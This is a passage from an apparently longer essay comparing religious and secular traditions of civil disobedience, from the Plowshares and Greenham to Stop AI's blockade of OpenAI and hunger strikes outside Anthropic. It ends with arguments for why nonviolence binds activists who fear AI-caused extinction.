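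Leo came closest to the worries of the AI safety movement on 30 October, when he spoke to participants in a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, among those present. Leo told them that the future of AI was not fixed in advance, that machines were tools, not persons, and that the world now needed institutions more than further ethical principles. He also said a reliable system was better than one that was "exceptionally powerful but whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled".

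That last remark concerns the model itself as well as its uses. A Catholic engineer could take it as a reason not to train a system that nobody knows how to control. But Leo was saying which kind of system is more valuable, and did not call building the less valuable kind a sin. In the same address he said people had a duty to reject AI's *applications* "when necessary".

### The talks in Geneva

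Leo did ask for one outright ban in the October address, when he urged the governments about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that a large majority wanted binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia and the United States weakened the text all week. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, delegates were still considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three,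 both phrases were gone, and governments had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that talks will continue until 2028.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem must now pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of the nuclear ban did this when they left a forum that worked by consensus and wrote their treaty at the United Nations. A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same route, but the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably stay out, as the nuclear-armed states stayed out of the ban.

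Eleven days after the Geneva conference ended, Leo encouraged winners of the Nobel Peace Prize to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace". Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* also quotes Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau, who warned that nuclear powers' military use of AI was increasing the danger of a nuclear attack by miscalculation. Opponents of nuclear weapons can oppose this use of AI without a new theology, because it worsens an existing danger.

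### Quakers, the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi

Other peace churches and groups have mostly lobbied. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby in Washington, has published papers on AI. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches signed an appeal against the use of AI in targeting. PAX, a Dutch organisation that grew partly out of the Dutch section of Pax Christi, helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013.

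Pacifists have their own reason to care about autonomous weapons, because nonviolent resistance usually depends on an opponent with a conscience. A Quaker who lies down in front of a truck relies on the driver to stop. *Speak Truth to Power* put its hope in soldiers who would refuse to fire on a crowd, and the American bishops wanted missile officers to refuse an order to destroy a city. A government with weapons that need no soldiers would not have to worry about such refusals. Pacifists who accept the risk of invasion, as Hunthausen did, would lose one of their few reasons to think an unarmed population could outlast an occupier.

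A few Christians have gone further and opposed a kind of AI rather than a use of it. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Christian leaders also signed the Pro-Human Declaration, in which a wide coalition asks that humans stay in charge of AI. These are the nearest Christian equivalents to a call for a nuclear freeze. But secular campaigners organised both, and their stated reasons do not depend on Christian belief.

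### Sisters at Palantir, theologians in court

Catholic sisters have filed shareholder proposals at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and immigration authorities. Shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can put such proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, and American nuns have used this method against weapons makers for decades. Their dispute with Palantir is about war and immigration enforcement, not about whether anyone should build advanced AI.

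The sisters have little chance of winning, because a special class of shares gives Palantir's three founders just under half of the votes. Most such proposals are only advisory anyway. But a proposal obliges the company to print the complaint or argue for leaving it out, and gives other shareholders a chance to support it. It is more like a prophet's speech to the king than a strike, except that the sisters own a little of the company and profit if it does well. A strict pacifist might tell them to sell, but they could answer that they would then have no say at the meeting.

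Anthropic, a leading AI developer, refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. A group of Catholic theologians filed a brief in the case supporting the company on both limits.

Catholic teaching supports the brief well on autonomous weapons, which *Antiqua et Nova* had already warned against. But the brief defends a company's right to restrict how a customer uses its product, and Anthropic was willing to do much other military work. Dorothy Day, who called the makers of the atomic bomb murderers, would have asked about that work too.

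### What Christians have gone to jail for

Police arrested many Christians at protests during these years, but not over frontier AI. The twenty-seven arrested at the Pentagon were protesting against the war on Iran. In January 2026 police arrested about a hundred clergy protesting against deportation flights at the Minneapolis airport. The immigration agency uses Palantir's software, but the clergy objected to the deportations themselves.

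Protests against drones are the nearest precedent. In 2009 fourteen people, several of them priests and nuns, walked into Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly armed drones by remote control. They objected to the drone killings, in which a human being still decided whom to kill.

A Christian campaign against AI comparable to the Plowshares movement would have drawn national attention, though a small local arrest might not have. The people who have blocked the doors of an AI company to stop its research belong to Stop AI, a secular group.

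### Why there is no Plowshares movement against AI

AI does good as well as harm, which is probably enough to explain why nobody has taken a hammer to AI hardware. Brendan Walsh's test allows protesters to destroy only what exists to get people killed, and a data centre that also helps to diagnose cancer clearly fails it. AI's benefits explain much less about milder lawbreaking, which need not destroy anything. Day's friends damaged nothing when they sat on park benches, and the evangelicals in the Capitol only prayed.

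No church has decided that building advanced AI is wrong. The Second Vatican Council called the destruction of cities a crime, and Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons, whereas Pope Leo has condemned some uses of AI and praised others. But the Catholic Workers were already refusing to take part in air-raid drills before the Council met. The lack of permission from bishops therefore seems to matter less than the lack of anyone in Dorothy Day's position who is convinced that building advanced AI is itself a sin.

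The few people willing to go to jail also had other things to protest in 2026. A Catholic Worker who could risk only one arrest that spring had to choose between protesting a war in progress and protesting a danger that many experts disputed. Choosing to protest the war makes sense, especially for someone who thinks in terms of the works of mercy. But Peace Pentecost combined several causes in 1985, so a shortage of time and people cannot be the whole explanation.

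The Vatican's friendliness towards the companies may also matter. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical, and Leo accepted his invitation "to walk together" (Álvarez Cuadrado, 2026, *Pope Leo presents Magnifica Humanitas*). In 2025 speakers from Google, IBM, Anthropic and Palantir joined Vatican officials at a conference on AI ethics, according to a USCCB report. Tegmark, who wants much tighter control of the companies, still praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*).

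Catholics who see the pope talking to AI developers may reasonably think it is too early to break the law. The Presbyterians, for example, had told their members to try regular means first. The meetings also make the companies more respectable, whether or not anything changes. But the pope's talks explain the caution of bishops better than that of Catholic Workers, who have never taken their lead from Vatican diplomats. Plowshares activists were going to prison in the early 1980s while the American bishops were questioning defence officials.

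The nature of the danger probably matters more than the Vatican's meetings. Day offered her days in jail as penance for Hiroshima, a wrong her country had already committed and she could describe in a sentence. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI have not happened, so a Christian who called its development a sin would have to rely on a forecast. In 1983 the American bishops declined to condemn deterrence outright, partly because that would mean judging "hypothetical events". Autonomous weapons are different, since they would kill particular people and would operate from fenced bases like those Christians have climbed into in protest since 1959.

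## Disobedience without a religious tradition, from the Committee of 100 to Stop AI, 1960–2026

A Plowshares activist could say that God had told her to act, that God would prevail even if she failed, and that Jesus had forbidden her to kill. She had usually also spent months answering questions from the people who would go to jail with her. The activists who locked an AI company's doors did not claim that God had sent them. Protesters without a religion have had to find substitutes for these beliefs and this preparation, and British opponents of the bomb were doing so by 1960.

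### Russell and Rawls on breaking the law

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known unbeliever, helped to found the Committee of 100 in October 1960. A hundred people put their names to its illegal protests so that the government could not single out a few leaders. In September 1961 a court jailed Russell, then 89, for a week because he would not promise to keep the peace. A few days later police arrested more than 1,300 people at a demonstration in Trafalgar Square.

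Russell justified disobedience by its likely results. He said in 1961 that he would not pretend to obey a government that was organising the massacre of mankind, and he defended sit-downs in the *New Statesman* largely as a way to get publicity. In the late 1940s, however, he had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Both times he was trying to prevent a nuclear war. Someone who reasons this way can move from supporting an ultimatum to joining a sit-down without changing his principle, because a new forecast of the results is enough to change his conclusion.

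The American philosopher John Rawls offered a firmer justification for civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his account, protesters act openly and nonviolently, and accept the penalty to show that they respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought such acts justified when the injustice is serious and clear, when ordinary appeals have failed, and when the law could withstand protests by every group with equally good grounds. He wanted protesters to appeal to principles of justice that their fellow citizens already share, and he did not think religious doctrine could replace those principles.

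Rawls's account suits a movement whose members share no faith, but it treats disobedience as permitted more than required. Someone who meets all his conditions and stays at home has done nothing wrong, whereas a Christian who believes God has called her to act would, by her own beliefs, be wrong to stay at home. Rawls also had clear injustices in mind, such as denying a minority the vote. A company that risks everyone's life without their consent may well be acting unjustly, but the public disagrees about whether AI companies are doing that, and an appeal to shared principles cannot settle that factual dispute.

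### Thoreau in jail and the women at Greenham

Henry David Thoreau is the usual secular source for acting without hope of success. He spent a night in jail in 1846 for refusing to pay a tax, in protest against slavery and the American war with Mexico. In an 1849 essay about the refusal, he wrote that nobody has a duty to devote his life to ending a wrong, but that everyone must at least avoid supporting it. The duty to avoid supporting a wrong holds even if the refusal changes nothing.

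Thoreau's reasoning works well for an engineer who resigns from an AI company. It is a much weaker justification for blocking the company's door, since a retired teacher who has never worked there can avoid complicity by staying away. It also does not rule out violence. In 1859 Thoreau publicly defended John Brown, whose armed raid on the arsenal at Harpers Ferry had left several people dead.

The women's peace camp at Greenham Common, an American air base in southern England, is better evidence that people can persist without a shared religion. Women walked there from Cardiff in 1981 to oppose the deployment of cruise missiles. Some were religious, but others came as feminists, socialists or worried mothers. After the missiles arrived in 1983, the women kept blockading the base and cutting its fence, and some went to prison. The last missiles left in 1991 under the treaty between Reagan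 and Gorbachev, and a few women stayed until 2000. Most supporters did not have to give up as much, because they could come for a weekend and go home.

### Gene Sharp and the 3.5 per cent

Gene Sharp tried to show that nonviolence makes sense for people with no moral objection to violence. He had gone to prison for resisting the draft during the Korean War and then worked for A. J. Muste, the minister who testified for the air-raid protesters. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers depend on the obedience of clerks, soldiers and workers, and he listed 198 ways to withhold it. Sharon Nepstad, the sociologist who studied the Plowshares, told Religion Dispatches that his work corrects the common belief that the government holds all the power.

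Sharp's theory also helps identify weak protests. An AI company depends on its engineers, investors and chip suppliers. A strike by its engineers would put the company in serious trouble, but strangers sitting outside the building aren't withholding anything it needs.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) gave Sharp's followers statistical evidence. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later added that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part at its peak.

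Activists quickly turned this observation into a target, which Chenoweth warned against in 2020. Two campaigns, in Brunei and Bahrain, had passed 3.5 per cent and failed, and many others had succeeded with far fewer people. Chenoweth also reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though violent ones had done much worse. Other scholars questioned how Chenoweth and Stephan had sorted the cases. In 2020, Alexei Anisin separated out campaigns that included rioting and found that they had done at least as well as strictly peaceful ones.

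Also, the original study was about overthrowing governments, expelling occupiers and winning independence, so it provides little evidence about how to get a technology banned. And if activists justify nonviolence by its success rate, evidence of a lower rate weakens their reason to remain nonviolent. Anisin's article would not persuade a Plowshares activist to riot, because Plowshares nonviolence does not depend on a success rate.

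### Consensus without worship

Secular protesters learned much of the Quaker method of decision-making from the Clamshell Alliance, which formed in 1976 to stop a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Staff from the American Friends Service Committee trained its members. Everyone who wanted to occupy the site had to join an affinity group, usually of ten to twenty people, who prepared together and looked after one another. Each group sent a spokesperson to a council, which decided by consensus. In the spring of 1977 police arrested 1,414 people at Seabrook and held many of them in armouries for up to two weeks, where they kept meeting in the same way.

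An affinity group can do some of what a clearness committee does, since ten people who have trained with a man may notice that he is desperate or looking for a fight. The larger council had more trouble in 1978, when the state offered the Alliance a legal rally in place of its next occupation. The leaders accepted without time to consult every group, and many members felt betrayed. Others broke away because they wanted to cut through the fence, which the Alliance's rules did not allow.

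Quakers can postpone a decision for years because they believe God will eventually lead the meeting to unity. The Alliance had no such belief and had to decide before the date set for its occupation, so a member who blocked a decision was only exercising a veto.

Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group founded in 2018, avoided that problem by letting any small group that kept to ten principles, including nonviolence, act in its name. Its blockades of central London in April 2019 led to more than a thousand arrests. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits the group's protests that year with getting Parliament to adopt the language of a "climate emergency" and recommends them as a precedent for an AI safety movement.

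The looser structure made it harder to stop anyone. In October 2019 a few groups planned to halt trains on the London Underground. Roughly seven in ten members who answered an internal poll opposed the idea however it was done, but the groups went ahead. At one station, furious commuters dragged a protester off the roof of a train. The protesters who disregarded the poll included Martin Newell, a Catholic priest with a Plowshares conviction, who was on a train roof at another station.

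Just Stop Oil, which grew out of the same circles in 2022, also showed that secular activists will risk long sentences. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of its supporters to between four and five years in prison for planning to block a motorway. The group ended its campaign the next spring, saying its demand for no new oil and gas licences was now government policy. Labour had promised this before it won the 2024 election, and it is uncertain how much the protests contributed.

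### The Plowshares in Sweden and Britain

The best evidence on what religion adds comes from activists who copied the Plowshares in less religious countries. Nepstad and Vinthagen (2008), in *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations*, compared the Swedish and British branches with the American original. Nepstad used the surveys and interviews from her book, along with notes from her time at Jonah House. Stellan Vinthagen, who had helped to found the Swedish branch, used its minutes and newsletters and his nearly fifteen years of experience as an activist. They called a branch successful if it kept acting over time, or if government policy or public opinion moved closer to its position. Vinthagen knew the Swedish branch well, but he was also explaining the failure of a group he had helped to build.

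The Swedish branch of Plowshares began with Per Herngren, who had taken part in an action in Florida in 1984. Sweden had no nuclear weapons, so he and his friends opposed its arms exports. Only about 4 per cent of Swedes went to church, and the activists dropped most of the Christian symbolism. One group tried using pig's blood, but it made the guard dogs aggressive. The activists kept the hammers, which they explained as a challenge to the habit of obedience that keeps an arms industry going.

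The Swedes also improved on the American groups by being more open. Jim Forest and others had criticised the Americans for secrecy. The Swedes told the police and the arms companies about their plans, leaving out only the date. They let anyone join their groups and invited relatives to raise objections before an action. They could be this open because Swedish courts were usually more lenient, although a few supporters got a year in prison for conspiracy.

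The Swedes cared much more about results than the Americans did. Hasse Leander, one of the activists, wrote in 1997 that Americans left the results "in the hands of God". He thought most Swedes would consider doing something else if they noticed their actions were not leading to change.

The branch broke up over internal quarrels. In 1989 its founders set up a commune, Omega, modelled on Jonah House, and 50 or 60 people moved to the area to live in it or support it. The commune collapsed after personal conflicts and disagreements about its purpose. Attendance at the activists' summer camps fell from 200 in 1992 to 60 in 1993 and 25 in 1995, as the organisers asked campers to stay longer and take more risks. In 1995 many of the activists formed an ordinary membership organisation, which grew to between 150 and 200 people. Members argued over whether to hold talks with the arms maker Bofors,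 and whether a few strong personalities were running a group that was supposed to have no leaders. By 2000 they had suspended the organisation.

In Britain, Angie Zelter made similar changes with a much better result. She had taken part in the campaign around a 1996 action in which three women smashed a fighter jet bound for Indonesia and were acquitted by a jury. She then planned Trident Ploughshares, a campaign against Britain's nuclear submarines at Faslane in Scotland. Zelter borrowed the Committee of 100's idea of finding at least a hundred people who would commit in advance. She and six others wrote the rules before recruiting anyone, and did not allow debate on them. Recruits joined affinity groups of three to fifteen people and could choose how much risk to take. Meanwhile, a few British Christians kept to the American model, which involved blood, prayer and prison.

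| Branch | Beliefs | Usual penalty | Record by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | mostly Catholic | one to two years in prison | about 50 actions since 1980 |
| Sweden | mixed, mostly secular | varied, with prison for some | ended by 2000 |
| Britain, "orthodox" | Christian | months in prison | four actions in a decade |
| Britain, Trident Ploughshares | mixed, mostly secular | a fine of about £50 | thousands of arrests over a decade |

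Nepstad and Vinthagen conclude that organisation made the difference. Both more secular branches recruited widely, offered less risky ways to take part and tried to win. The Swedes recruited first and then argued about everything. Because they treated their organisation as a model of the society they wanted, each dispute became a matter of principle. Zelter's recruits had little to argue about and rarely met outside their own small groups.

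The comparison shows that a movement can last without religious belief, and that belief alone will not keep one going. The British Christians had the same theology as the Berrigans but few communities to support them. Corrigall-Brown (2008), reviewing Nepstad's study, adds that the German, Dutch and Australian branches, unlike the Americans, also failed to win legitimacy through religious teaching and never fully mobilised.

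However, these movements asked for different sacrifices. A £50 fine is much lighter than two years in prison, and no secular branch in the comparison kept up the American level of risk for long. One Swede observed that people who had served a sentence were more likely to leave, because they felt they had done their part. Susan van der Hijden, a Catholic who tried to plan an action with members of Trident Ploughshares, said of suffering for a belief, "It was normal for us. It was kind of horrifying to them."

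Belief and organisation are also hard to separate. Nearly 60 per cent of the Americans who answered Nepstad's survey had lived in a Catholic Worker community for at least a year, and about a third had belonged to a religious order. They already knew how to share a house and money, which the Swedes had to learn from scratch. Organisation seems to explain which branches survived, while belief probably explains how much their members were willing to sacrifice. Neither conclusion is certain, because there are so few cases and Britain's own bomb and large peace movement must also be taken into account.

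### Stop AI and the locked doors

Sam Kirchner, a former engineering technician, and Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller who had protested over abortion rights and the climate, founded Stop AI in 2024. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares the group's approach with that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. People in the AI safety movement had mostly preferred to work with companies, research centres and governments, partly because they wanted those institutions to take them seriously.

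In an undated proposal, Stop AI demands a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than people and the destruction of every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The group argues that no experiment can prove such a system will never want something that leads to human extinction, so even a cure for cancer would not justify building one. It also argues that predicting too early a date would do no harm, because people would have more time. This overlooks the harm from the ban itself. Stop AI accepts that phasing out smaller systems too quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but prefers that to extinction.

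Stop AI promises that it "will never turn violent", but it defends the promise mainly by citing Chenoweth's finding that nonviolence works about twice as often as violence. It hopes to bring 3.5 per cent of the population into peaceful protest, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth studied revolutions, and the group justifies applying that research to its own campaign by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. It also treats Just Stop Oil as proof that barricades work.

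On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* notes that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Police told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, but they refused to move.

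Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a city college for more than 40 years, was one of the Stop AI activists who blockaded OpenAI's headquarters. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she later said of the risk that AI would kill everyone within one to three years. "What would you do?" She told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*) that she was willing to accept the consequences. Her lawyer planned to argue that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm.

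In June 2026 a jury convicted her on four misdemeanour counts, including trespass. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed the count of interfering with a business on free speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve. She began her term on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already been jailed in December 2025 for allegedly returning to OpenAI against a court order, but he was awaiting trial at the time.

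Kaufmyn's protest meets most of Rawls's conditions, since she acted openly, hurt nobody and accepted her punishment. It less clearly meets his condition that ordinary political appeals be tried first. After the verdict she said Stop AI was turning its attention to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". A critic could fairly ask why the group had not concentrated on legislators first.

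Plowshares activists expect to be convicted and may regard it as an honour, but Kaufmyn had hoped to persuade the jury. The jurors had heard Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, testify for the defence, and she was surprised that they still convicted her. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said, though she also said she would carry on.

### The allegations against Sam Kirchner

According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, in November 2025 during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. By Hall's account, Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and did not think nonviolence was working. On 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He failed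 to appear in court the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in April 2026, and the public accounts of what he said and did all come from other people.

Stop AI expelled him. Its members say they alerted the police and warned AI companies. The group then said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against the companies' employees, and that it still cared about him. At a press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn looked into the camera and asked him to get in touch.

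This was a responsible way to treat a friend who might be dangerous, and it embarrassed the group a good deal. But its members acted only after the alleged assault. Several had once lived together in a house in West Oakland, so Kirchner was not as isolated as Norman Morrison, who told no one his plans. They had seen how intensely he feared for his family. It is impossible to know whether months of Plowshares-style preparation would have helped him.

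In April 2026 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, on suspicion of trying to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that he had a manifesto warning of human extinction. He had never been a member of Stop AI, but months earlier he had asked on its online forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. The ban on such talk protected the forum but could not replace a clearness committee, because nobody there knew him well enough to ask why he wanted to know.

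Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised Stop AI and the larger group PauseAI, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it would be wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of these groups. Lubrano is right about blame, and people who sincerely expect a catastrophe can hardly keep quiet about it. But Weiss-Blatt's warning gives them a reason to say which acts are forbidden as clearly as they describe the danger.

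### PauseAI and the hunger strikers

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the most dangerous AI development but refuses to break the law. Kirchner and Reichstadter both belonged to it before founding Stop AI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal tactics. Elmore prefers "democratic change through democratic means". Abe Fortas took a similar position in 1968 when he told protesters to speak, sue and vote.

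Hunger strikes fall between these positions because they are drastic but usually legal. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that three men fasted in San Francisco and London in September 2025. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days and asked to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not respond. He stopped when his body began to shut down.

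A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, thought the fast would not coerce the company and would mostly reach people who already agreed. The contributor also suspected a hidden purpose, to show loyalty to other radicals. Max Weber had made a similar complaint about vanity. Dorothy Day could have answered the objection about results, since she fasted in Rome in 1965 as a prayer for the bishops and for the hungry. A secular faster who wants a company to change its plans has no comparable answer if the company ignores him.

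In late November 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, began another fast outside Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists his demands, including an end to AI systems that improve themselves and that the company spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. On 2 December, his tenth day, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures.

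Some people are ready to go further. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before police removed them. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers joined a protest at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Those who don't go this far are not necessarily insincere. Most Catholics who condemned nuclear weapons never trespassed in protest, and someone who believes that AI may kill everyone may also believe that she will do more good in a laboratory or a legislator's office than in jail.

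### If only results count

Stop AI's members often quote Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, as giving a 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Suppose someone who shares that fear believes that a violent act would kill one person and lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the act would save 8,000 lives on average. The numbers in this example are invented, but anyone who judges acts only by their results needs a reason to reject the conclusion that the act is justified.

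The most obvious reason is that the estimate is almost certainly false. Other researchers would continue the work, and the public would side with the victims. Governments would treat anyone who warned about AI as a potential threat, so the people best placed to reduce the danger would lose their influence. This argument is very good in every realistic case. Its weakness is that it is another forecast, and a desperate person can persuade himself that peaceful methods have failed and that things are now different.

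A stronger reply is that nobody should trust himself to make this calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about extinction inspired much of the AI safety movement, argued in 2008 that human minds are so prone to self-serving error that a person who concludes he must do something terrible for the greater good should doubt the conclusion. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in 2016. If a thousand people each judge whether a drastic act would help, and any one of them can carry it out alone, the person who acts will probably be the one who has made the largest mistake. So a rule against violence that nobody reopens will produce better results than a thousand private judgements, and a person most needs that rule when he feels surest that he is an exception to it.

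Even so, this rule is justified by its results. People who want a firmer limit can appeal to rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to another person, whatever good might result. On this view, killing a researcher is wrong because her life does not belong to the activist. But Nozick expressly left open whether these limits hold when breaking them would avert a moral catastrophe. Michael Walzer allowed an exception for a "supreme emergency", such as Britain faced in 1940, and human extinction would be a worse emergency.

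Even if researchers are not innocent in Elizabeth Anscombe's sense, because they are helping to create the threat, activists have a right to use force against them only if the danger is real and close, the force is likely to stop it, and no milder means are available. None of these conditions is met. The harm is disputed and lies in the future, others would replace any researcher stopped by force, and activists have not run out of peaceful methods. Rights therefore rule out violence in any situation that activists actually face, even if philosophers disagree about imaginary ones.

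An unbeliever can also hold that killing the innocent is always wrong, even in an emergency. Anscombe doubted in 1958 that the idea of a moral law made much sense without a divine lawgiver, but she thought people could still call an act unjust and refuse to do it. However, an unbeliever lacks John Howard Yoder's assurance that God will put things right in the end, so she has no reason to expect anything better afterwards if she refuses to kill and the world ends.

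A group can spare its members from having to settle these questions in a crisis by fixing its rules in advance. Trident Ploughshares set its rules before anyone joined and did not let recruits renegotiate them. Someone who has promised nine friends never to use violence has a reason to keep that promise that does not depend on the latest news about AI.

Religious communities have needed such protection too. In 1534 Anabaptists who expected the end of the world seized the German city of Münster, forced residents to be baptized or leave, and executed opponents. The survivors' successors became some of Christianity's most consistent pacifists. Four centuries later the Mennonites, who descend from that movement, failed for many years to stop Yoder from abusing women.

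Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister in Florida, reasoned that using force to save an unborn child was as right as using it to save any other child. His church expelled him. In July 1994 he shot and killed a doctor who performed abortions and the man escorting him. The day before his execution in 2003, Hill told reporters that he expected a great reward in heaven.
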